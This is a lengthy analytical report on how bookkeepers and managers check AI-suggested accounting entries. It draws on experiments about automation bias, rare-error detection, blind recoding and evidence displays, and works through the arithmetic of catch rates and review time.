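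A useful rationale therefore points to something the reviewer can check quickly and that would look different if the entry were wrong. In the rationale for the $12,000 machine, the claim about replacement parts meets both conditions. The three earlier payments to repairs are just as quick to check, but they would be the same whether the company had bought a machine or a service, so q is close to zero.

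A rationale can reduce the effort of checking only if the reviewer opens it. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people could not answer until the whole explanation had appeared, whereas a QuickBooks user has to hover over an icon to see one. Some people may prefer not to look. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied people who used an AI's predictions to make lending decisions, where explanations could reveal that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. A business owner who wants to count a family dinner as a business expense has a similar reason not to read the rationale. In another of Chan's experiments, people undervalued explanations even when the explanations improved their decisions.

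### An invoice, an overhaul and a dinner

Matching a payment to an invoice is the easiest of these three cases to check. The software might match a $1,480 payment to a supplier's March invoice and explain that the supplier and amount agree. If the supplier charges $1,480 every month and the April invoice is also unpaid, that rationale fits both invoices. A better rationale would quote the invoice number from the payment reference. The reviewer could then compare it with the number on the March invoice in a few seconds, and a wrong match would be obvious.

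A reviewer can only partly check whether a cost is an asset or an expense. Suppose a company pays $12,000 to overhaul an old machine. If the work only keeps the machine running, the cost is a repair expense, but if it adds years to the machine's life, the cost usually belongs in an asset account. The rationale can help by pointing to the invoice line that describes the work. Quoting the accounting rule is less likely to help, as the emissions experiment suggested.

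When an invoice supports either of two treatments, the rationale alone may determine which one the reviewer accepts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference (the study of cause and effect in data) analyse a dataset with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked later to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

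Every participant had an agent that argued for its option, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the recommendation. Either choice was also defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. But a company could end up with an accounting policy that nobody there consciously chose. A reviewer's written justification would not reveal this if it repeated the AI's reasons.

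The $260 anniversary dinner is the hardest case for an outside bookkeeper because the only useful check is to ask the owner, which may take a day or two however much detail the explanation gives about restaurants.

A suggested account may even discourage the bookkeeper from asking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that paired hard questions with wrong AI advice. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that access to the advice cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. People declined to answer more often when right answers were rewarded and wrong ones penalised, but still far less often than people without AI. The experiments compared people who had AI advice with people who had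 none, so seeing an answer, with or without a rationale, could make a bookkeeper less willing to leave the dinner unclassified.

If the owner is the reviewer, the check takes almost no effort, because the owner remembers the dinner. A rationale about how restaurants are usually recorded gives the owner no reason to think back to it. A note that no business purpose is on record, followed by the question "Who was this dinner with?", would prompt the owner to do so.

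## How volume, rare errors and divided responsibility weaken review

Even reviewers who know enough to spot a mistake can be more likely to miss it when there are many entries, when errors are rare, or when other people might catch them. An owner who remembers the anniversary dinner can correct that entry in seconds, but it may be number 1,140 on a list of 2,000. By then the owner has approved a long run of correct entries and may be approving the rest by habit.

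### Ten seconds an entry

Reviewing a month's 2,000 entries at 10 seconds each takes about 5.6 hours. Ten seconds is enough to read the supplier, the amount, the account and a short rationale, but rarely enough to open the invoice. Participants in the emissions experiment spent 48 seconds on each table, and at that pace the review would take almost 27 hours. Categorising the same entries by hand would take about 19 hours at the 34 seconds per entry that people took in the Digits study.

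If finding and reading an invoice takes two minutes, as in the earlier example, checking all 2,000 would take 67 hours. A reviewer who spent the whole 5.6 hours checking invoices would get through 167 of them. A random selection of that size would include about 5 of the 60 errors.

Reviewers therefore have to choose which entries to examine, and they will probably choose the ones that look unusual. They might notice the $12,000 machine because the amount is large, but they are very unlikely to notice the $89 server charge when it is filed under Office Supplies for the twelfth month in a row.

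### How checking fades

Complacency means checking less than the risk of error warrants because the system is usually right. It is one cause of over-reliance.

Users can stop checking invoices without being lazy. Suppose a new user opens the invoices for 20 entries in the first week, and 3% of the software's entries are wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so more than half of such users would find no errors. If opening the invoice reveals only half of the errors, the chance of finding none rises to 74%. It would be natural for these users to stop opening invoices, but 20 entries are too small a sample to justify it.

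Later experience does little to correct it, since approving an entry shortens the list immediately and a missed error may never surface.

Checking less can even be sensible for the reviewer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who bear the cost of checking while their employer judges the outcome. Some rationally check less than the employer wants, and very small differences in checking ability can produce sharply different behaviour. The earlier formula for whether a check is worthwhile shows how. Suppose 3% of entries are wrong, an error costs $100 and a check costs $2. A bookkeeper whose checks reveal 70% of errors saves an average of $2.10 per check and should check every entry, while one whose checks reveal 65% saves only $1.95, less than the check costs, and should check none.

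### The arithmetic of rare errors

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Suppose each entry makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. The levels of suspicion form a bell curve centred on 0 for correct entries and another centred on 2 for wrong ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, so here d′ = 2. The curves overlap because some correct entries look odd and some wrong ones look fine.

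The reviewer flags an entry when suspicion exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and produces more false alarms. The threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

t = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)],

where p is again the share of entries that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm.

If half the entries are wrong and both mistakes are equally serious, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1, which catches about 84% of the wrong entries. If 3% are wrong, there are 32 correct entries for every wrong one, so the best threshold rises to 2.74 and the catch rate falls to 23%. The table applies three thresholds to the usual month of 2,000 entries, 60 of them wrong.

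| Threshold suited to | Threshold | Catch rate | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of entries wrong, equal costs | 1.00 | 84% | 50 | 308 |
| 3% wrong, equal costs | 2.74 | 23% | 14 | 6 |
| 3% wrong, a miss costs ten times a false alarm | 1.59 | 66% | 40 | 109 |

The reviewer's ability is the same in all three rows. The reviewer makes the fewest mistakes in the second row, with 46 misses and 6 false alarms, or 52 in total. Approving everything unread would produce 60 mistakes, so 5.6 hours of review reduces the total by only eight.

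Treating a missed error and a false alarm as equally harmful is unrealistic when the error is serious. Investigating a correct entry wastes a few minutes, whereas recording the purchase of a machine as repairs can spoil a loan application, so the third row is a better target for large or unusual entries. For a $15 purchase recorded in the wrong expense account, a threshold close to the second row's may be reasonable.

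The calculation also gives a reason to distrust catch rates from experiments with many planted errors, such as the emissions experiment, because people who come to expect errors have good reason to flag more. However, the model simplifies by assuming that all errors are equally hard to see. An outside bookkeeper has a d′ close to zero for the owner's anniversary dinner, and moving the threshold won't help them tell it from a business meal.

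### Rare targets in experiments

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where participants look for an object such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In one artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, so training does not remove it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer.

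Earlier vigilance research had people watch for brief signals, which they could miss by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the person moves on. An entry awaiting approval does too, so a bookkeeper who misses an error in it had the chance to look longer.

*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes two common explanations for the effect. People may demand stronger evidence before they report a target, which is the threshold shift calculated above, or they may stop searching sooner. In bookkeeping, stopping sooner would mean approving an entry from its rationale without opening the invoice. The reviewer would then have less information as well as a higher threshold, so the catch rate could fall below the calculated one. In some settings, part of the effect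 is simply that people press the button for "nothing here" too fast out of habit, as a reviewer might after clicking Post many times in a row.

Rarity matters for each kind of error separately. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* had people look for several targets at once, and they did better on the more frequent ones. A reviewer who corrects a misfiled software subscription every week may stay alert to that error and still miss one in the year's only machine purchase. The paper also found that rewards weakened the effect, which fits the third row of the table, where missing an error costs more.

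The low-prevalence effect has otherwise been hard to reduce. Of seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, only one improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes other attempts with similarly disappointing results, and notes that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

None of the participants were reviewing ledgers. Spotting a conceptual error may require knowing the accounting rule, whereas anyone who looks in the right place can see a weapon. Bookkeepers probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but the fourfold increase is specific to the task in which it was measured.

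### When the software improves

Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 3% to 1%. With equal costs and the same sensitivity, the reviewer's best threshold rises again and the catch rate falls to about 10%. The reviewer finds 2 of the 20 errors and misses 18. That is fewer than the 46 missed before, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the software.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that people become harder and more expensive to motivate as oversight turns into a search for rare, unpredictable failures. For example, suppose a firm pays reviewers a bonus for each error they find, and checking an entry takes $2 worth of their time and reveals 80% of errors. If 3% of entries are wrong, the bonus has to be about $83 for checking to be worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, it has to be $250, which would tempt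 some reviewers to argue that correct entries are wrong.

This argument is about incentives, and actual behaviour may differ. In the emissions experiment, three correct AI values at the start did not make people complacent, but reviewing three tables takes a few minutes, and a bookkeeper may use the same software for years.

### Accountants who use AI

Choi and Xie's study is the largest body of evidence in this report from accountants at work. They surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025 and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms that used one company's AI-based accounting software. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post quoting the working paper at length, reports that nine of the accountants worked for a partner firm and almost all the others used its software. According to MIT Sloan,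 about 10% of the respondents used AI daily and another 10% had never tried it.

Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week than those who did not. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, and more on client communication and quality assurance. Their ledgers used 12% more accounts, and they closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner.

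Choi and Xie treat the last two results as signs of better reporting, and they may be, but neither measures whether the entries are right. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of splitting a broad payroll category into bonuses, benefits and meals, which makes the accounts more informative if each payment is filed correctly. But mistakes can also increase the number of accounts in use. If a company correctly files ten payments for the same software under Software, it uses one account. If the AI files seven there, two under Office Supplies and one under Training, the company uses three accounts and its ledger looks more detailed, but three of the ten entries are wrong.

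A faster close is also ambiguous, because a firm can finish sooner either by keeping its records in better order or by no longer looking into small differences. The firms also chose whether to use AI, so those that did may already have been better organised.

To deal with this problem, Choi and Xie planned an experiment that would assign AI at random. Their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), proposes recruiting about 300 accountants for tasks such as categorising transactions and reconciling accounts, and lists errors among the things to study. In a pilot reported in the working paper, people with AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately than people without it.

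Higher accuracy with AI suggestions means better entries, but it is weak evidence of how well people catch the AI's errors. Human accuracy in the Digits study was 79%. If a participant approved every suggestion from an AI that is right 97% of the time without reading any of them, accuracy would rise 18 points to 97%, but the participant would catch none of the AI's errors. Calculating the catch rate would require knowing which of the AI's suggestions were wrong and what participants did with them.

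Senior accountants intervened more often than juniors when the software's confidence was low. Accountants with one standard deviation more experience also used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which need more judgement.

A reviewer can still change an entry without catching an error. Suppose 30 of 100 low-confidence entries are wrong. A senior accountant who changes 50 might fix 25 of the errors and replace 25 correct entries with wrong ones, leaving the total at 30. Choi and Xie's finding suggests that seniors direct their effort better, and a count of right and wrong changes would show how much better.

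### An AI employee called ALEX-3

Giving an AI a name and a job title may affect how carefully managers check its work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* with managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources. Those in finance reviewed five budget documents with built-in errors, and those in human resources reviewed five job descriptions. They had 20 minutes, or four per document.

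Managers in the same field all saw the same documents, but the researchers varied the supposed author. A third of the managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another third read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. Of 1,261 managers who took an initial survey, 813 completed the experiment and passed an attention check, and 713 of those submitted reviews that the researchers could score.

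Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught 41% of the errors, and about 30% of their flags were false alarms. Calling the author an AI employee made no significant difference on average. The managers routinely review such documents in their work, and they had far more time per document than a bookkeeper has per entry.

The label did matter in one subgroup, the 23% of managers who said in the initial survey that their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or work chart. Their accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower for ALEX-3's documents than for the AI tool's, a relative fall of 16%. It did not fall comparably for the human Alex's documents.

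Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is easily mistaken for a catch rate. It combines the catch rate, which statisticians call recall, with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a set of documents contains 20 errors. One reviewer raises 10 flags, all correct, which gives a precision of 100%, a catch rate of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. Another raises 40 flags, which include all 20 errors, for a precision of 50%, a catch rate of 100% and the same F1. A business worried about errors in its books would much prefer the second reviewer.

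In the subgroup, managers caught 37% of the errors in the AI tool's documents, and their catch rate was about 7 percentage points lower for ALEX-3's. At those rates, they would miss about 70 of every 100 errors in ALEX-3's documents, compared with 63 in the AI tool's.

This result needs some caution. If the subgroup made up the same 23% of the 713 scored managers, it had about 164 people, or roughly 55 for each supposed author. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they could not assign managers to companies, so something else about companies with AI on their charts may explain the difference. Company size, the technology industry and daily AI use did not produce the same pattern. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports the same 16% fall from the version of the paper published in July 2026. Some summaries do not limit the finding to this subgroup.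 For example, BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) states that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, which readers would take to mean managers in general.

### Someone else will catch it

Managers in the subgroup also held themselves less responsible for ALEX-3's documents than for the AI tool's. When asked to divide 100 points of accountability, they gave themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI about 8 more. Most of the responsibility they gave up therefore went to a system that cannot lose a bonus or answer to a tax inspector. One manager whose company has an AI agent named Kevin told the researchers that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake (Krass, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*).

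The same managers were more likely to want someone else to review the work when it came from ALEX-3. Almost everyone in the experiment asked for a further review when it was free, so the researchers also offered one that affected managers' prize tickets. Managers who requested it gained tickets if they had caught less than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. In the subgroup, requests rose from 50% with the AI tool to about 72% with ALEX-3.

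Wiles told HCAMag that such managers were "kicking it down the road". A kinder reading is possible, because they had caught fewer errors and their requests for help matched their actual performance better than those of managers in the subgroup checking the AI tool's work. Asking for help was the right decision, provided that the next person reviews the work properly.

A second review can add almost nothing if each reviewer counts on the other to catch errors. One reviewer who catches 50% of errors misses 30 out of 60. Two such reviewers would miss 15 if their misses were unrelated. But if relying on each other lowers each reviewer's catch rate to 30%, together they miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the errors, or about 29, which is only one fewer than the single reviewer missed. In a small company, the bookkeeper may assume that the owner will notice anything odd, while the owner assumes that catching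 errors is the bookkeeper's job.

### Teachers and a harsh mark

In another experiment, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. The exercise had five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, so anyone could find the error in the mark by counting. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

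When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark. Those who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.59 points away, a gap about 14% larger. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, which gives the paper's main figure of a 22% larger gap under the AI label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

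The overall size of the error is as interesting as the effect of the label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark, and even when the 5 carried a colleague's name, almost half of that error remained on average. Some teachers may have thought the five answers deserved different weights, but others evidently stayed close to a number they had reason to reject.

Teachers did this even though they rated the AI lower than the human colleague in both cases, on qualities such as ability and fairness. A bookkeeper with a low opinion of AI may therefore still fail to correct it. In the harsh case, teachers who rated the AI's ability more highly tended to change its mark less, and Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger, postgraduate and technologically confident teachers deferred to it most. The result for younger teachers resembles Choi and Xie's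 result for junior accountants, while the result for postgraduates is a reason not to choose reviewers by their qualifications alone.

If people read strictness as competence, reviewers might question prudent-looking errors less than errors that make the company look richer. Booking the $12,000 machine as repairs looks prudent because it lowers the year's profit. This is a guess, since nobody in this experiment was keeping books, but a firm could test it by planting both kinds of error.

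### Losing the skill to check

Reviewing depends on knowledge that people acquire partly by doing the work. Carrasco's audit experiment gave weak evidence of this. If AI prepares the books, experienced bookkeepers may get out of practice and trainees may never learn to do the work. MIT Sloan raises the second possibility when it asks how firms should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI.

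A reviewer who loses skill, unlike one who becomes complacent, can be as careful as before and still miss more errors and raise more false alarms. In the signal-detection example, a reviewer who treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm catches 66% of errors and raises 109 false alarms. If the reviewer's sensitivity drops from 2 to 1.5, the best catch rate with the same weighting falls to 49%, and false alarms rise to about 122.

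It is an open question whether accountants who use AI are losing skills. Choi and Xie's two surveys were only four months apart, too short a time to see skills fade. Respondents who used AI spent less time entering data and more on quality assurance, which could make them better reviewers. A trainee who reviews 300 entries a day sees more kinds of transaction than one who types in 50, but learns from them only if someone points out missed errors.

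### Trusting the AI too little

Choi and Xie, quoted by CFO Dive, write that less experienced accountants may also "under-utilize" the AI's suggestions. The same junior bookkeeper could accept a doubtful accrual and reject a sound categorisation.

A reviewer who distrusts the AI can make the books worse while looking diligent. Suppose a bookkeeper ignores the AI on 200 ordinary entries and categorises them by hand. At the 79% accuracy of the people in the Digits study, those entries would contain 42 errors, compared with 6 at the AI's error rate of 3%. The bookkeeper may well have fixed most of the AI's 6 errors and can point to each correction.

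More often, distrust only adds time to the review. In Asare and McDaniel's study, auditors retested more of a stranger's work but did not find more errors in individual items. A reviewer with the same general distrust of an AI may recheck the arithmetic on every invoice, where current models make few mistakes, and have no time left to ask what the new unit on the packing line is.

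## Review procedures that change the catch rate

A reviewer who rechecks every sum has less time to ask what the company bought for $12,000. A firm can redirect reviewers' effort by changing what they see, when they see the AI's answer, and which entries they examine closely. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from outside bookkeeping. The most comparable evidence comes from statistics offices, where clerks assign codes to written descriptions much as bookkeepers assign bank transactions to accounts.

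### Putting the invoice beside the entry

Accounting software can open the invoice, contract or bank line at the relevant passage and display it next to the proposed entry. A reviewer who needs two minutes to find and read each invoice can check 180 entries in six hours. If the display cuts that to 30 seconds, the reviewer can check 720.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposed a compact "evidence packet" for software that reads financial documents. In one example, a bank statement prints a payroll payment as (480,000.00), with brackets to show that money is going out. The packet would contain an image of that figure, its position on the page, the text as printed and the number the software took it to mean. It would also give the column, the running balance, the confidence score and the result of any arithmetic check. A reviewer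 could then tell whether the software had misread a digit, lost the minus sign or used the wrong column.

Evidence can also prevent false alarms. One of Lonkar's invented documents lists an invoice for 24,780 rupees that the customer settled by paying 24,280 after a deduction of 500. A reviewer who saw only the bank line might reject the match, but the customer's payment notice explains the difference.

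Lonkar's proposal describes a design but reports no experiment, and it mainly addresses mechanical errors. To help a reviewer catch a conceptual error, the packet must include the invoice's wording as well as its figures. If the software crops the machine's invoice to its total, the reviewer sees $12,000 on both the invoice and the entry and approves it. The reviewer also needs to be able to open the whole document with one click, because software can select the wrong evidence. In the *FinBalance* tests, about half of a sample of otherwise correct entries did not cite the right set of documents.

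Some evidence suggests that pointing people to the right passage saves time. In *HoT* (2025), people judged whether language models had answered arithmetic and reading questions correctly, and they worked faster when coloured highlights linked the answer to facts in the question. The paper also cites earlier research in which good highlights saved time and effort but poor ones made people less accurate, so a display that opens at the wrong line could make reviewers less accurate too. Even a perfect display cannot show that a restaurant bill was for an anniversary, or that an invoice never reached the software.

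### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, as the Greek teachers did with the mark of 5. A program could therefore hide the account the AI chose until the reviewer has chosen one. It could instead ask the reviewer just one question before showing the AI's choice, such as whether the purchase is an asset or an expense.

Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. It cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which some participants had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. Those participants over-relied on the AI significantly less than people who saw ordinary explanations. Stricter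 prompts led to better decisions, but people found them less pleasant to use.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, reports that forcing functions reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such prompts failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. A bookkeeper who has reached entry 1,140 may not want to think hard either, and could learn to pick any account just to get past the prompt.

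Showing people an AI's full solution can make them think more than withholding part of it. *AI Watchdog* describes another experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the whole solution.

A person who decides first can still switch to the AI's answer afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had answered a puzzle and then learned that the AI disagreed. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching. Someone with an even chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, and confidence helps only if the first answer was right. Harding and colleagues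 found that auditors are often too sure of their judgements about errors.

A reviewer who takes 34 seconds per entry, as in the Digits study, can choose accounts from scratch for 100 selected entries in just under an hour, compared with 19 hours for all 2,000. The procedure still misses any error the reviewer would have made alone, such as booking the machine as repairs after reading only the bank line.

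### Recording the entry twice

Blind recoding removes the temptation to defer to the AI. One person records the entry without seeing the AI's answer, a program compares the two, and someone investigates the differences.

The American health statistics agency has used a similar method to check medical coding, in which clerks assign a standard code to a written description such as a cause of death. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* describes the agency's practice in the early 1980s. Studies at the agency and the Census Bureau had found that checkers who could see the first clerk's code were biased towards it. In some cases they caught as few as 30% of the wrong codes, although they almost never changed a right one. Checkers who coded independently were much more accurate on medical descriptions, but checking with the code in view worked better for simple facts such as age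 and sex.

This is the closest match in the research to approving an account that someone else has chosen. The first coder was a person and gave no rationale, but the checker likewise read a short description and decided whether a proposed category fit. The 70% was the worst result, not an average.

Blind recoding takes more staff time because someone does the work again. The agency originally used three coders and accepted any code that at least two of them chose. In a study of death records, all three agreed on 90.3% of the codes. Those codes were right 98.5% of the time, compared with slightly under 80% when only two coders agreed. The agency later switched to two coders and used a third only to settle disagreements, which it expected on about 6.7% of codes. This change and smaller samples together cut annual staff time on these checks by 75%.

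Experiments on typing data also favour doing the work twice. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets by typing everything twice and resolving the differences (double entry), typing once and comparing the result with the sheet by eye, or typing once without checking. Checking by eye left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. In another experiment, *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) found that checking by eye left 14 times as many errors as double entry, and that reading the data aloud also worked better than checking by eye.

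Copying a number is easier to check than choosing an account, because the right number is on the source sheet and any difference from it is an error. When someone assigns a category, such as an account or an occupation code, a difference may be a matter of opinion. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports error rates of 10% to 20% for variables such as occupation and industry. In some tests, the same coder coded the same cases twice and gave more than 10% of them a different code the second time.

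Resolving disagreements can therefore take longer than the recoding itself. Suppose a person recodes all 2,000 entries with the 79% accuracy of the Digits participants, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with at least 47 of the AI's 60 errors, but also with about 407 of its correct entries. At two minutes each, investigating these disagreements takes 15 hours, on top of the 19 spent recoding. A bookkeeper who knows the client and is right 95% of the time would disagree with 57 errors and 97 correct entries, and would need about five hours to investigate them.

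Either way, a small firm has the resources for blind recoding of only some entries, preferably those that require judgement. Blind recoding also fails when the AI and the bookkeeper lack the same fact. If neither knows that the dinner was personal, both will choose Meals and the program will report a match.

### Marking the doubtful parts

Highlighting leaves the AI's answer in view but directs attention to the parts most likely to be wrong. The best-known test is a field experiment by MIT and the consultancy Accenture. It included 140 of Accenture's research staff, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024). Chakraborty is an Accenture executive, and the firm sells advice on using AI.

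MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which participants wrote two summaries of company profiles, using text from ChatGPT as they saw fit. One group received plain text. Another saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of information that ChatGPT had left out. A third saw the same markings, plus purple for statements that matched the prompt or other sources.

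People with plain text detected 17% of omissions. Those who saw only errors and omissions marked detected 54%, and those who also saw the purple markings detected 48%. The plain-text group also missed more errors than the groups with error markings, 31% more in one task and 10% more in the other.

Adding purple highlights made the work 43% slower than with plain text in one task and 61% slower in the other. Marking only errors and omissions did not change the time taken by a statistically significant amount. Highlighting what is probably right therefore seems a poor use of a reviewer's attention.

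The result on omissions is the most useful for bookkeeping, since a reviewer of proposed entries cannot see a missing one. A bookkeeping version of the blue list would show suppliers who normally bill every month but have no bill this month. It would not have caught the $2,000 delivery from a supplier who bills only occasionally.

However, an accounting program may not mark errors as well as the tool in the experiment did. That tool was hypothetical, and people helped to produce its markings. The researchers also left some errors unmarked on purpose, but the article does not give a separate detection rate for them. That rate matters because people may assume that unmarked text is safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages in AI text, warns of this risk. It adds that measuring a model's uncertainty by checking whether it repeats its answer works worst on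 confident mistakes, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

A firm also can't reliably find out whether the markings work by asking its reviewers. All three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes the MIT researcher Gosline, who thinks users may overestimate their ability to detect AI errors.

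### Making it easy to say no

People in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment rejected fewer values when they had to type a correction. An accounting program could put a "Query" button beside "Post", so the reviewer can stop an entry without knowing the right answer.

Lonkar's design allows the reviewer to confirm, correct or escalate, and to reject the software's interpretation without losing the original evidence. The program would record each action with its time, a reason and any later correction. Anyone checking the log could then see if a reviewer had approved 300 entries in five minutes.

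A Query button could especially help with missing-fact errors, because an outside bookkeeper reviewing the anniversary dinner should answer "I don't know". But the button alone may not make the books more accurate, because someone has to answer the queries, and making it easier to reject entries will probably increase false alarms as well as catches, as it did in the emissions experiment.

Removing bulk approval has even less evidence behind it. It would stop users from posting a screenful of unread entries at once, but they could still approve entries one by one without reading them. At two seconds a click, a bored reviewer could get through 2,000 entries this way in about 67 minutes. A more selective rule would keep bulk approval for small, familiar payments and block it for large amounts, new suppliers and accounts where mistakes are costly.

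### Choosing which entries to check

Most software selects entries for review by confidence alone, which leaves out the errors it is confident about. It also ignores how much a mistake would cost. Lonkar's rule weighs the cost of an error against the cost of checking, as the earlier formula did, but starts from the probability that the entry is right, which is what a confidence score estimates. Review is worthwhile when

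q < 1 − r − c/L,

where q is the probability that the entry is right, r is the probability that it will still be wrong after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error.

The confidence a firm needs to accept an entry without review depends on how much an error would cost. Suppose an entry has a 97% chance of being right, and review costs $2 and leaves a 0.6% chance of error. If an error would cost $50, the threshold is 95.4%, so the firm should accept the entry unchecked. If an error would cost $1,000, the threshold is 99.2%, so the firm should review it.

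A firm can approximate the rule with a few simple filters:

| Send for review | An error this could catch | An error this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts over $2,500 | The $12,000 machine booked as repairs | The $89 server charge under Office Supplies |
| A supplier's first entry | The first server charge, before it becomes a precedent | The same charge a year later |
| Entries in Repairs, Interest and Rent | A loan repayment recorded as interest | A personal dinner under Meals |
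| Low confidence scores | A guess based on an unclear bank line | A confident mistake |

The account filter has to name the accounts where errors end up. A firm worried about missing assets should look in Repairs, because a machine recorded there by mistake won't appear in Machinery. A filter for bills that arrive just after year-end would also help catch expenses recorded in the wrong period, such as December's electricity.

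### Six hours, spent two ways

Suppose a bookkeeper has six hours to review a month's 2,000 entries, 60 of them wrong. Reading every rationale allows 10.8 seconds per entry. Reviewing only 150 chosen entries allows 2.4 minutes each, enough to open the invoice and compare it with the supplier's earlier ones.

Assume that reading the rationales catches 20% of all the errors, and that close review catches 80% of the errors among the 150. These are illustrative rates, not measurements. Reading then finds 12 errors and leaves 48. The result of close review depends on the selection:

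| Errors among the 150 chosen entries | Share of all errors | Caught | Left in the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (the average for a random choice) | 7.5% | 3.6 | 56.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 12 | 48 |
| 30 | 50% | 24 | 36 |
| 45 | 75% | 36 | 24 |

The two methods tie when the 150 entries include 15 errors. That requires an error rate of 10% among the chosen entries, compared with 3% overall. In general, close review catches more errors when

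share of errors selected × catch rate in close review > catch rate from reading rationales.

The comparison depends most on the share of errors selected for close review. If the filters pick up half of the errors, close review still catches more than rationale approval does, 18 errors against 12, when its catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. If the firm picks entries at random, even a perfect reviewer would find only four or five errors on average. If a bookkeeper could catch 40% of errors from the rationales alone, the filters would have to pick up half of the errors for close review to match that at an 80% catch rate.

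Close review can be the better choice even when it finds fewer errors. Suppose 10 of the 60 errors are serious, and the filters select 8 of those but only 2 of the 50 small ones. Close review would catch about 8 errors, compared with 12 from reading. But about 6 of those 8 would be serious, whereas reading would catch 2 serious errors if it caught serious and small errors at the same rate.

The comparison also makes reading look more efficient than it is, because 10.8 seconds per entry leaves no time to investigate a suspicion. If the reader flags 2% of the correct entries, that adds 39 false alarms to the 12 catches. Investigating all 51 flags at two minutes each would take another 1.7 hours.

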